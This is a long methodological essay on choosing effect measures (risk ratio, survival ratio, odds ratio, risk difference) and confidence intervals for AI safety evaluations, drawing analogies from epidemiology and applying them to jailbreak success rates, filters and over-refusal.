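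*Mindel C. Sheps* (Huitfeldt, 2022) explains Sheps's reasoning with two of her examples. A polio vaccine can only help people who would otherwise get polio. If it never causes polio, 1 minus the risk ratio is the share of those people it protects. Smoking can only kill people who would otherwise have survived, so if it never saves anyone, 1 minus the survival ratio is the share of those people it kills. The percentage increase in deaths has no such meaning. Entomologists had been using a formula equivalent to 1 minus the survival ratio for insect sprays since 1925.

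Monotonicity means that the effect never goes the other way. If no prompt in suite S got worse, the update fixed 400 of the 500 failures, or 80%. If 50 prompts got worse, it fixed 450 failures, or 90%, and broke 10% of the prompts that used to be safe. Doctors can't check monotonicity directly, because they can't observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. Testers can run both versions of a model on the same prompt, but they need several responses from each, because random sampling can change the outcome even when the model stays the same.

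Huitfeldt and colleagues turned Sheps's argument into a causal model in which unobserved "switches", such as a gene that causes an allergic reaction to penicillin, determine whether a treatment affects a person. When only one type of switch matters, and it is equally common in two groups and unrelated to baseline risk, one ratio will be the same in both groups. This is the survival ratio if the switch makes the treatment cause the outcome, and the risk ratio if it makes the treatment prevent the outcome.

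In their main example, a study in Israel found that a Covid-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, by 3.2. For a patient with an unusually high baseline risk of 1%, this risk ratio predicts a risk of 3.2% after vaccination. The same study implies a survival ratio of 0.999973, which predicts a risk of about 1.0027%. A doctor using the risk ratio might advise the patient against the vaccine because of an added risk about 800 times larger than the one predicted by the survival ratio. Huitfeldt and colleagues consider the smaller figure much more realistic, but acknowledge that the switch might be more common among people already at high risk.

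A similar mistake is easy to make with jailbreaks. Suppose an attack raises the success rate from 5% to 50% on one suite. Applying its risk ratio of 10 to another suite with a baseline of 20% gives an impossible rate of 200%. Applying its survival ratio of 0.526 gives 58%, and applying its odds ratio of 19 gives 83%.

An analyst who doesn't know in advance whether an effect will be harmful can use the switch relative risk, which is the risk ratio when the rate falls and the survival ratio when it rises. One version runs from −1 to 1 and never predicts a rate below 0% or above 100%, but its values on opposite sides of zero are hard to compare. For example, halving a risk from 2% to 1% gives −0.5, while doubling it from 2% to 4% gives only about 0.02.

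Sheps's rule also depends on which condition is the baseline. Switching off the filter that stops 80% of harmful completions raises their rate from 10% to 50% on one suite and from 18% to 90% on another. Following the rule means using the survival ratio, because the risk rises. But the survival ratio is 0.56 on the first suite and 0.12 on the second, while the risk ratio is 5 on both.

Huitfeldt and colleagues allow for this mechanism but argue that it is rare in biology. Its equivalent would be a gene that prevented all allergic reactions unless the carrier took penicillin. Our ancestors never took penicillin, so natural selection would have spread such a gene to everyone long ago, and it couldn't explain why patients differ today. Nothing similar stops a developer from removing a filter or fine-tuning away a model's safety training. For AI systems, it makes more sense to ask which responses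 the change acted on than whether the rate went up or down.

### The case for the odds ratio

In *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers should stop using the risk ratio because it mixes the strength of an effect with how common the outcome is, while the odds ratio measures only the strength.

Their argument draws on diagnostic testing. In one invented example, 77% of people with lung cancer smoked at least ten cigarettes a day, compared with 58% of people without it. If these percentages stay fixed while the share of the population with lung cancer rises from 10% to 90%, the odds ratio stays at 2.42, but the risk ratio falls from 2.24 to 1.11.

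This shows that the risk ratio must vary if the odds ratio is constant. The reverse is also true, so the example doesn't show which is constant in practice. Doi and colleagues reply that they don't need to assume the percentages are fixed, only that they don't depend on how common the outcome is. They consider this logical because each percentage comes from a separate group, one with the outcome and one without.

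The filter is a counterexample, because it does exactly the same thing in both suites, yet the percentage of safe responses that come from the filtered system depends heavily on the baseline. If we combine the responses from before and after the filter was introduced, 17% of the unsafe responses and 64% of the safe ones on suite S come from the filtered system. On suite T, which has a higher baseline, the figures are 17% and 89%.

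The statistician Frank Harrell later joined the group, and Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2022) restated the case in *The Odds Ratio is 'portable' across baseline risk but not the Relative Risk*. "Portable" means that the same value can apply to groups with different baseline risks. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on combining medical trials, calls the risk ratio a reasonable choice but repeats the main objection that, unlike a single odds ratio, a single risk ratio cannot hold across studies with very different baseline risks, because no risk can exceed 100%.

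That limit is a serious problem for a risk ratio above 1. It doesn't affect a risk ratio or survival ratio below 1, because a fraction of any possible rate is also a possible rate. Anyone who follows Sheps's rule therefore avoids the limit. The odds ratio never predicts an impossible rate, but its prediction can still be badly wrong. If the update in the invented example were a filter, applying the odds ratio of 1/9 from suite S to suite T would predict a rate of 50%, when the true rate would be 18%.

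Xiao, Chen and colleagues replied directly to Doi and colleagues in a paper that Tedeschi (2023) cites. They questioned whether the odds ratio is portable and suggested using bivariate generalized linear mixed models instead. These models estimate the rates in both groups together, so they don't have to assume that any single measure is constant.

Huitfeldt and colleagues replied with a mathematical argument that they call an impossibility theorem. Suppose two groups have the same mix of switches but different baseline risks. If the switches alone determined the value of a measure, that value should also hold for the two groups combined. For an odds ratio, this is only possible if the treatment has no effect or if the groups have the same risks after all. So an equal mix of switches can't explain why an odds ratio is the same in groups with different baseline risks.

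The theorem doesn't rule out a constant odds ratio that arises in some other way, and its authors warn against overgeneralizing from it. The theorem may also matter less for language models than for patients. A model that samples its words has some probability of complying with each prompt, and a change such as the logit adjustment can shift all those probabilities by the same amount on the log-odds scale. Whether safety training usually does this is an open question.

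### When a risk difference carries over

Colnet and colleagues favour the risk difference because applying it to a new population often takes less information. Suppose an update lowers the unsafe-response rate by 40 points on English prompts and by 10 points on Zulu prompts. If a new mix is 70% English and 30% Zulu, its risk difference is 0.7 × (−40) + 0.3 × (−10), or −31 points. The tester can calculate this without knowing any baseline rates, provided that the effect within each language is the same on the new prompts as on the old ones. With risk ratios, the tester would also need the baseline rate for each language.

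A simulation to test the idea included six patient characteristics that influenced the outcome. Four of these were not equally common in the original and new populations, but only two of the four changed the size of the treatment effect. Adjusting for those two was enough to carry the risk difference over to the new population, while the other measures required adjusting for all four.

That simulation used a numerical outcome with no upper or lower limit. Pass-or-fail rates have both, and the authors use Russian roulette to show what can go wrong. Each player has a one-in-six chance of being shot, but may also die of something else during the study. If b is the risk of dying from other causes, the total risk for a player is

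b + (1 − b)/6

The risk difference is therefore (1 − b)/6. It is 15 percentage points for people with a 10% baseline risk and less than 2 for people with a 90% baseline risk, although the gun is equally dangerous for everyone. The survival ratio is 5/6 in both groups. To apply the risk difference from one population to another, a researcher would need to adjust for everything that affects the baseline risk and differs between them.

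An attack that turns a fixed share of refusals into compliance follows the same formula as the gun. A filter's risk difference instead grows with the baseline rate. The risk difference will therefore often lose the advantage that Colnet and colleagues found for it when it is applied to safeguards and attacks, unless the tester first groups the prompts so finely that baseline rates hardly vary within a group.

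### What medical trials show

One way to try to settle the dispute is to check which measure varies least across real trials of the same treatment. Doi and colleagues collected 140,620 trials from 14,960 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of several trials) in the Cochrane database. Odds ratios were not associated with how common the outcome was, while risk ratios moved towards 1 as it became more common. But these trials tested thousands of different treatments, so we can't conclude from this pattern that any one treatment has the same odds ratio at every baseline risk.

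The same data also seem to favour the risk ratio in one respect, because within meta-analyses risk ratios varied much less between trials than odds ratios did. Doi and colleagues attribute this to the limited range of the risk ratio when outcomes are common, and don't regard it as a sign of real consistency. They have a point. The logarithm of a risk ratio is always closer to zero than the logarithm of the matching odds ratio, so the lower variation on that scale is partly a matter of arithmetic.

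Huitfeldt and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Deeks as convincing evidence that risk ratios are stable for treatments that reduce risk. They also cite a warning by Poole and colleagues that standard tests detect variation better in some effect measures than in others. For treatments that increase risk, they say researchers still need to test whether the survival ratio is stable.

None of this settles the question for language models, because filters and jailbreaks don't work like drugs, and baseline rates on jailbreak suites can range from near zero to near 100%. But running two versions of a model on ten suites is far easier than running ten clinical trials, and testers can then plot each suite's new rate against its baseline rate.

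If the risk ratio is constant, the points lie on a straight line through (0%, 0%). A constant survival ratio gives a straight line through (100%, 100%), and a constant risk difference gives a line parallel to the diagonal. A constant odds ratio gives a curve. With an odds ratio of 1/9, the largest fall is from 75% to 25%, and the falls get smaller as the starting rate approaches 0% or 100%.

Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, point out that doctors generally assume a constant risk ratio, so that risk under treatment rises in a straight line with baseline risk and the patients at highest risk benefit most. Their model, based on standard curves for how patients respond to drugs, predicts that patients at moderate risk benefit most. A tester could check whether a mitigation helps more on suites with high baselines or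 on those with moderate ones, as long as the judge's error rates and the number of attempts are the same across suites.

### Modelling many factors at once

An evaluation may vary the model version, the attack, the topic and the language at once. Analysts usually estimate the effects of these factors with logistic regression, which adds them on the log-odds scale. Each coefficient is the logarithm of an odds ratio with the other factors held fixed.

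The log-odds scale is convenient because it has no limits, so any sum of effects converts back to a rate between 0% and 100%. Suppose 10% of plain English requests succeed, an attack multiplies the odds by 6, and translating the request multiplies them by 3. Together, they raise the odds from 1/9 to 2, a success rate of 67%. If the 6 and the 3 were risk ratios, the predicted rate would be 180%. *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta-analysis* (Bakbergenuly, Hoaglin and Kulinskaya, 2019) describes the choice as one between the mathematical convenience of the odds ratio and the simpler interpretation of the risk ratio.

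An analyst can have both by fitting the model with odds ratios and reporting rates. Given an odds ratio and a baseline rate p₀, the new rate is

p₁ = OR × p₀ / (1 − p₀ + OR × p₀)

In this model, an update with an odds ratio of 1/9 lowers the success rate from 67% to 18% for translated requests that use the attack, and from 10% to 1.2% for plain English requests. Most readers will find these success rates far more useful than the odds ratio.

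Even Doi and colleagues recommend converting odds ratios into risk differences for interpretation. They illustrate this with a prostate cancer treatment that had a pooled odds ratio of 0.64 and a pooled risk ratio of 0.75 for deaths from the disease. At a baseline risk of 10%, their formula gives a number needed to treat of about 30 with the odds ratio and 40 with the risk ratio. (The paper itself gives 58 and 80, which are the values for a baseline of 5%.)

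Researchers don't always make the conversion. In *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011) looked at 193 trials with a yes-or-no main outcome in five leading medical journals. Twenty-four trials reported an odds ratio for that outcome, and in five of those the odds ratio differed from the risk ratio by more than 100%.

Logistic regression can also make a constant effect appear to vary. The filter described earlier has an odds ratio of 0.18 on a suite with a 10% baseline and 0.02 on one with a 90% baseline. With enough data, the interaction between the filter and the suite would be statistically significant. A reader might conclude that the filter worked better on the second suite, even though it blocked 80% of the harmful completions on both.

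### Refusals and over-refusals

Most safeguards affect two outcomes, because a change that makes a model refuse more harmful requests may also make it refuse more harmless ones. The best measure may be different for each outcome.

Suppose the filter that stops 80% of harmful completions also blocks 1% of the harmless answers the model would otherwise give. On a suite of harmless prompts with an over-refusal rate of 0.2%, the filter raises the rate to 1.2%, a risk ratio of 6. On a suite of more ambiguous prompts, where the model already refused 5%, the filter raises the rate to about 6%, while a risk ratio of 6 would have predicted 30%. On both suites, the survival ratio is 0.99 and the risk difference is about one percentage point. Huitfeldt and colleagues note that when harms are rare, the risk difference is nearly as stable as the survival ratio. This supports an older recommendation in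 medicine to report benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute terms.

Two common measures from medical diagnostic testing combine both outcomes into one score. They carry over easily if a refusal is treated as a positive test result and a harmful prompt as a case of disease. Youden's J is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds of refusal on harmful prompts divided by the odds of refusal on harmless ones. Neither depends on the proportion of harmful prompts in the test, which is an advantage over accuracy, but both lose information about which kind of error a model makes.

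| Model | Refuses harmful prompts | Refuses harmless prompts | Youden's J | Diagnostic odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 81 |
| B | 99% | 55% | 0.44 | 81 |
| C | 45% | 1% | 0.44 | 81 |

Models B and C score the same on both measures, even though B refuses more than half of harmless requests and C complies with more than half of harmful ones.

Youden's J and the diagnostic odds ratio can also rank real models in opposite orders. In Anthropic's system card, Claude Opus 5 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.8 on harmful requests and slightly better on benign ones. If every harmless response counts as a correct refusal, Youden's J is slightly higher for Opus 4.8 (0.971) than for Opus 5 (0.963), but the diagnostic odds ratio is much higher for Opus 5 (about 29,000) than for Opus 4.8 (about 11,000). The gap in odds ratios is large because the odds ratio is very sensitive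 to differences between rates close to zero.

Reporting both rates lets developers apply them to the requests their own users send. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Model B would comply with 10 of the harmful requests and refuse 549,450 harmless ones, while model C would comply with 550 and refuse 9,990. Choosing B over C would mean refusing 999 more harmless requests for each additional harmful request refused. If half the requests were harmful, it would mean refusing only one more.

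## Estimating an effect when prompts are shared or failures are rare

The examples so far treated every event rate as exact. But each rate comes from a limited number of prompts, and a different set of similar prompts would give a slightly different rate. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation, and a 95% confidence interval usually extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The textbook formulas assume that all responses are independent and that both passes and failures are fairly common. These assumptions can fail when two systems answer the same prompts, when testers sample each prompt several times, or when a system almost never gives an unsafe response.

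### Two systems on the same prompts

Both versions of the invented model answered the same 1,000 prompts in suite S, so the tester can sort the prompts by their results before and after the update.

| | Attack succeeds after | Attack fails after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds before | 95 | 405 | 500 |
| Attack fails before | 5 | 495 | 500 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The update fixed 405 prompts and broke 5. The other 590 had the same outcome both times, so they cancel out of the risk difference, which is (5 − 405)/1,000, or −40 points. If F is the number of fixed prompts, B the number of broken ones and n the total, the standard error of the risk difference is

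SE = √[F + B − (F − B)²/n] / n

This comes to 1.6 points. Treating the two runs as separate samples would instead give √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n], which is 1.8 points. Reducing that to 1.6 points with different prompts for each version would require about 1,360 prompts per version.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that pairing reduces the standard error when two models tend to pass and fail the same prompts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that pairing can increase it when the models tend to fail on different prompts. Readers who have only the two success rates for suite S can't tell which is the case. The 100 attacks that succeed after the update might all have succeeded before, or might all be new, so the standard error could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.1 points. Miller recommends publishing the paired difference,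 its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores.

Pairing also changes the precision of the ratios. In this example, it slightly narrows the 95% interval for the risk ratio of 0.20, from 0.164 to 0.243 without pairing to 0.167 to 0.239 with it.

McNemar's test checks whether the two versions have different event rates, using only the prompts whose outcome changed. If the rates were the same, each of those 410 prompts would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, and a split of 405 to 5 would be almost impossible. Smaller suites give less clear results. If an update fixes eight prompts and breaks two, the chance of a split at least that uneven, assuming equal rates, is 10.9%. The mid-p version of the test counts only half the probability of the observed split, which makes it less conservative and lowers the figure to 6.5%.

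The p-value would be the same whether the suite had 100 prompts or 10,000, but the risk difference would be −6 points in the first case and −0.06 points in the second. A tester should therefore report the effect and its interval as well as the test. Dividing 5 by 405 also gives an odds ratio for suite S, conditional on the prompt. The next section explains why this ratio is 0.012 rather than 1/9.

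### Several responses to each prompt

Suppose a tester samples ten responses to each of 100 prompts, and 10% of the responses are unsafe. Treating all 1,000 responses as independent gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. But if ten of the prompts always produce an unsafe response and the other ninety never do, the nine extra responses to each prompt add no information. The standard error for new prompts of the same kind is then 3.0 percentage points.

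To avoid this mistake, Miller clusters by prompt, first averaging the responses to each one. To compare two systems, the tester subtracts one system's average from the other's on each prompt, then calculates the standard error from how much these differences vary across prompts. Extra responses reduce the randomness in each average but not the variation between prompts. In Miller's example, where the prompts' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second response per prompt cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of responses could cut it by more than two-thirds.

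Whether differences between prompts count as error depends on the estimand. If the tester only wants to know how the model behaves on these 100 prompts, the standard error in the all-or-nothing example is zero, because another run would give the same result. The pooled figure of 0.9 points is wrong whether or not differences between prompts count as error.

In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the prompts as fixed and give each one its own refusal probability. They tested GPT-4o mini on the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench. Each probability has a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which favours values near 0% and 100%. If the model refuses r times in n responses to a prompt, the updated distribution is Beta(0.5 + r, 0.5 + n − r). They then draw a value for every prompt from its updated distribution, calculate a summary such as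 the average or the minimum, and repeat this 10,000 times to see how uncertain the summary is.

The model refused most of the prompts more than 95% of the time. But the analysis gave a 90% probability that the model refused at least one prompt less than 2% of the time. An attacker using that prompt would succeed on almost every attempt. An average refusal rate would not show this.

The method can also choose to sample next the prompt where another response should reduce uncertainty the most. On JailbreakBench, this took 54–84% fewer responses than sampling all prompts equally when the aim was to count the prompts with a refusal probability above a threshold of 80% or lower. With a threshold of 95%, it took no fewer responses. To compare two systems, Kher and colleagues choose each prompt jointly and send it to both, so that differences between the systems can't come from differences in the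 prompts. In a simulation, this identified the better system in 84% of runs, compared with 73% for equal sampling on the same budget.

Drawing probabilities for two systems would also give intervals for the risk difference, risk ratio or odds ratio. But separate priors for each prompt can distort the results when failures are rare and there are few responses per prompt. If a model gives three safe responses to each of 100 prompts, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior gives each prompt an average failure probability of 12.5%, so the estimated failure rate for the whole suite is also about 12.5%, even though the model never failed. With 100 safe responses per prompt, the estimate would be about 0.5%. A hierarchical model reduces this problem by using all the responses to estimate how failure rates vary between prompts.

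Results on different prompts can also be correlated. On a reading benchmark with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. (This threefold gap came from grouped questions, although the software library *evalci* (2026) attributes it to repeated sampling.) On a maths benchmark that repeats each question in several languages, the ratio was 1.9. Jailbreak suites that include translations or paraphrases have a similar structure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions, keeping all versions of each question together.

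Prompts can be dependent even when they aren't paraphrases of each other. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) ran four sets of attacks on two small, older models and grouped the prompts by the similarity of their text. They estimated that standard methods overstate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At the upper end, the correct standard error would be about 2.4 times the reported one.

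On one set of attacks, the ordinary success rates were 31% and 21%, but the grouped analysis gave 26% and 24%. When people defined the groups, the rates were 20% and 23%, reversing the order. Part of the change comes from giving every group equal weight, which changes the estimand as well as the standard error.

### When the updated system never fails

Suppose that on another suite of 300 prompts, the number of successful attacks falls from 3 to 0. The risk difference is −1 percentage point. The risk ratio and the odds ratio are zero, so their logarithms are minus infinity. The usual standard error of the log odds ratio, √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), can't be calculated because a is zero. A developer could truthfully say that the update eliminated 100% of successful attacks on this suite, but that would be a very poor guide to its effect on other prompts.

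One common solution is a continuity correction, which adds a small number to every cell of the two-by-two table. Most people add 0.5, but the odds ratio depends heavily on the number chosen.

| Added to each cell | RD (points) | OR | 95% interval for the OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.0 | 0 | cannot be calculated |
| 0.1 | −1.0 | 0.03 | 0.00006 to 17 |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.14 | 0.007 to 2.7 |
| 1 | −1.0 | 0.25 | 0.03 to 2.2 |

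With a correction of k, the odds ratio is roughly k/(3 + k), so it depends mostly on k and the three old failures, and hardly at all on the 300 safe responses after the update. Changing k from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the odds ratio from 0.14 to 0.03 with the same data, so 0.14 is not a reliable estimate of how well the update works. The survival ratio is 1.01 and needs no correction, because both versions gave many safe responses.

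The usual interval for the risk difference is −2.1 to +0.1 points, but it is too narrow. Its formula estimates the updated system's variance as p₁(1 − p₁), which is zero when the test records no failures, as if the tester knew that the system could never fail. The hybrid score interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recognise as better for small samples, is −2.9 to +0.4 points.

If both versions answered the same prompts, the tester can use the Bonett–Price interval. To compute it, the tester adds 1 each to the fixed and broken counts and 2 to the number of prompts, then applies the paired formula. The resulting interval is −2.4 to +0.5 points.

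All three intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no improvement. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.25, or 0.125 with the mid-p version. If the updated system never fails, the result is significant at the 5% level only when the old one fails at least six times, or five with mid-p.

### Upper bounds and intervals

A run without failures still limits how high the failure rate is likely to be. If the true rate is p, the chance of 300 safe responses in a row is (1 − p)^300. That chance is 5% when p is 0.99%, so the tester can report an upper bound of about 1% with 95% confidence. For n responses without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% would require about 3,000 such responses.

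The calculation assumes that responses are independent. If the 300 responses came from 100 prompts sampled three times each, and each prompt produced either all failures or none, the bound would be about 3%.

Several methods give a two-sided 95% interval for a rate. For 0 failures out of 300, their upper limits are slightly higher than the one-sided bound of 1%.

| Method | 0 of 300 | 3 of 300 | Good for |
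|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate ± 1.96 standard errors | 0% to 0% | −0.1% to 2.1% | large suites with rates well away from 0% and 100% |
| Wilson score | 0% to 1.3% | 0.3% to 2.9% | a single rate, including in small suites |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0% to 1.2% | 0.2% to 2.9% | guaranteed coverage, usually with a wider interval |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.01% to 1.2% | 0.4% to 2.9% | small suites, and extending the analysis to ratios |

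Bowyer and colleagues compared these methods on simulated evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95%, while exact intervals were generally too wide. With clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters contained the true rate as often as it should at every sample size.

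Exact and Bayesian methods also work for the odds ratio when one system has no failures. For 0 failures in 300 against 3 in 300, an interval based on Fisher's exact test runs from 0 to 2.4. A Bayesian interval with uniform priors runs from 0.006 to 1.5, and the same calculation gives a 94% probability that the updated system has the lower failure rate.

Bowyer and colleagues favour the Bayesian interval because the exact one tends to be too wide. But their main simulations drew the true rates evenly between 0% and 100%, which exactly matches the uniform prior and is unrealistic for safe models. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as the usual ones, which are a fairly weak comparison.

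Arawjo reached a different conclusion about paired data when choosing defaults for evalstats, his statistics library for small AI evaluations. In his simulations, the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage than the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, which became less reliable above about 125 prompts. Evalstats therefore uses Bonett–Price for paired differences in pass-or-fail results. It also uses Wilson intervals for single rates and the mid-p version of McNemar's test. For samples of under 100, Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data. On paired pass-or-fail data, none of the bootstrap methods reached the intended coverage even with 100 prompts. His recommendations cover samples of 15 to 100, so applying them to a suite of 300 is an extrapolation.

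A narrow interval for a rate can still leave a ratio very uncertain. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that can stop an evaluation once the interval is narrower than a chosen width. After 72 responses without a failure, the exact interval would be less than 5 percentage points wide, but a true failure rate of 4% would still be plausible.

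When the average score is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before checking it. Applying this adjustment to the exact interval would raise the number of responses required from 72 to 368. Testers lose this protection if they score safe responses as 1 and unsafe ones as 0, because the adjustment applies only to averages near zero.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

When failures are rare, the precision of a risk ratio depends mainly on the number of failures. Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting an update that halves the failure rate, using separate prompts for each version and a 5% significance level. Miller's sample-size formula gives about 200 prompts per version for a fall from 20% to 10%, 2,300 for a fall from 2% to 1%, and 23,500 for a fall from 0.2% to 0.1%.

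Public safety suites are often too small for the last two comparisons. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that commonly used suites typically contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that researchers often test on a subset of as few as 40.

Beyer and colleagues' main example, first released in 2025, compares two models from 2024, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An OpenAI paper had reported that o1 was both safer on harmful requests and less prone to over-refusal than existing models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Beyer and colleagues estimated the counts by measuring a figure in that paper, then tested the differences without pairing.

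On StrongREJECT, a suite of 313 harmful prompts, o1 responded safely to 274 and Sonnet to 247, with a p-value of about 0.004. On XSTest, used to measure over-refusal, o1 correctly answered 232 of 250 harmless prompts and Sonnet 222, with a p-value of about 0.12. The risk difference for over-refusal (o1 minus Sonnet) is −4 points, with a 95% interval of about −9 to +1, and the risk ratio is 0.64 (0.37 to 1.13). These results are compatible with o1 over-refusing much less often than Sonnet or slightly more often. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size would need about 820 prompts per model.

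A paired analysis might change the result on XSTest, because both models answered the same prompts. If the estimated counts are right, o1 wrongly refused 18 prompts and Sonnet 28. The mid-p version of McNemar's test would give a p-value below 0.05 if both models wrongly refused at least 11 of the same prompts, but the totals don't show the overlap.

The StrongREJECT result also depended on the automated judge. When people checked the responses, the safe rates were 92% for o1 and 90% for Sonnet, and the p-value rose to about 0.38. Beyer and colleagues still consider the OpenAI paper's overall findings well supported, but only because the paper also included tests on larger internal datasets.

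## Why the odds ratio changes when groups are merged

Suppose the developer merges suites S and T into one benchmark of 2,000 prompts. The old model gave unsafe responses to 500 prompts in S and 900 in T, so its merged rate is 70%. The updated model gave unsafe responses to 100 prompts in S and 500 in T, so its merged rate is 30%.

| | Suite S | Suite T | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate before | 50% | 90% | 70% |
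| Rate after | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| RD (points) | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| RR | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Survival ratio | 1.8 | 5 | 2.33 |
| OR | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The merged risk difference is the same as in each suite, and the merged risk ratio and survival ratio fall between their values in the two suites. But the odds ratio is 1/9 in both suites and (600/1,400)/(1,400/600) = 9/49, or about 0.18, when they are merged. A developer could truthfully report that the odds of a successful attack fell ninefold in each suite and 5.4-fold overall. The gap would be the same with a million prompts in each suite, so it isn't sampling error.

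### Why odds don't average like rates

The suites are the same size, so each merged rate is the average of the two suite rates. The merged log-odds, however, are not the average of the suites' log-odds. Before the update, the log-odds were 0 in S and 2.20 in T, and their average, 1.10, corresponds to a rate of 75%. After the update, they were −2.20 and 0, and their average corresponds to a rate of 25%. A fall from 75% to 25% would have an odds ratio of exactly 1/9. The actual merged rates, 70% and 30%, are both closer to 50%, so the merged odds ratio is closer to 1.

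The merged odds are a weighted average of the odds in the two suites, where each suite's weight is its share of the safe responses. The update changes these weights. Before the update, S had 500 of the 600 safe responses, so the merged odds were (5/6 × 1) + (1/6 × 9), or 2.33. Afterwards, S had 900 of the 1,400 safe responses, so the merged odds were (9/14 × 1/9) + (5/14 × 1), or 0.43. The odds fell ninefold in both suites, but the merged odds fell by less because the weight of suite T, where the odds are higher, rose from 1/6 to 5/14. With the old weights, the merged odds after the update would have been 0.26 and the odds ratio would have stayed at 1/9.

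Palmer (2021), in *Parameter collapsibility and noncollapsibility in statistical models*, gives a more general explanation, which he credits to the statisticians John Neuhaus and Nicholas Jewell. It relies on the plot of new rates against baseline rates described earlier, where every constant measure except the odds ratio gives a straight line. The average of two points on a straight line is also on the line. A constant odds ratio of 1/9 instead gives the curve

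p₁ = p₀ / (9 − 8p₀)

Suite S is on this curve at (50%, 10%) and suite T at (90%, 50%). Merging the suites averages the two points, which gives (70%, 30%). Because the curve bends, this average lies above it. At a baseline of 70%, the curve gives a new rate of 20.6%.

The odds ratio changes when groups are merged because the line from old rates to new ones is curved. According to Palmer, many people guess that the cause is the model's non-linear scale. That can't be the cause, because risk ratios also come from a model on a non-linear scale, the logarithm of the rate, and they don't have this problem. The line is also curved for the complementary log-log model, which assumes a constant log ratio, so the log ratio in the earlier example of repeated attempts changed when only half the prompts were vulnerable.

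How much the odds ratio changes depends on how far apart the baseline rates are and how common the event is. If the same odds ratio of 1/9 applied to two suites of equal size with baselines of 1% and 5%, the merged value would be 0.113 instead of 0.111. *Defining, Quantifying, and Interpreting "Noncollapsibility" in Epidemiologic Studies of Measures of "Effect"* (Whitcomb and Naimi, 2020) calculates the change for many combinations of effects. In one set, a quarter of the population has a risk factor that multiplies the odds of disease by 10. An exposure that triples the odds in both groups has a merged odds ratio of 2.78 when the baseline risk is about 1% in people without the risk factor, and 2.35 when it is about 10%. When the risk factor and the exposure each multiply the odds by 1.5, the merged value is still 1.50 to two decimal places. Merging therefore changes the odds ratio little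 when failures are rare, but jailbreak suites can have baselines as far apart as those of S and T.

### Collapsibility and its weights

A measure is collapsible if, when nothing confounds the comparison, its value in merged data is always a weighted average of its values in the groups. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki, 2017) proves that the risk difference and the risk ratio are collapsible and that the odds ratio is not.

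The merged risk difference is the average of the groups' risk differences, weighted by each group's share of the prompts. Suites S and T each contain half the prompts, so the merged value is ½ × (−40) + ½ × (−40), or −40 points.

The merged risk ratio is the average of the groups' risk ratios, weighted by each group's share of the baseline events. The old model had 1,400 failures, 500 in S and 900 in T, so the merged risk ratio is (5/14 × 0.20) + (9/14 × 0.556), or 0.43. Weighting by prompts instead would wrongly give 0.38. Weighting by baseline events works for any set of groups. If a group has n prompts, a baseline rate of p₀ and a new rate of p₁, then multiplying its baseline events, n × p₀, by its risk ratio, p₁/p₀, gives n × p₁, its events after the update. Adding these up over all groups and dividing by the total number of baseline events gives the merged risk ratio.

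The merged survival ratio is also a weighted average, with each suite weighted by its share of the baseline non-events. Suite S had 500 of the 600 safe responses at baseline, so the merged ratio is (5/6 × 1.8) + (1/6 × 5), or 2.33.

One counterexample shows that the merged odds ratio need not be a weighted average of the group odds ratios. Any weighted average of 1/9 and 1/9 is 1/9, but the merged odds ratio is 9/49. Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki give another example, an invented drug trial in which the odds ratio is 3 for men and 3 for women but about 2.8 for everyone together.

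The merged odds ratio also depends on each group's share of the prompts. If 90% of the prompts came from S and 10% from T, the rates would be 54% before the update and 14% after it, and the odds ratio would be 0.14 instead of 0.18. The developer could change the merged odds ratio by adding prompts to either suite or removing them, even though the update had the same odds ratio in both.

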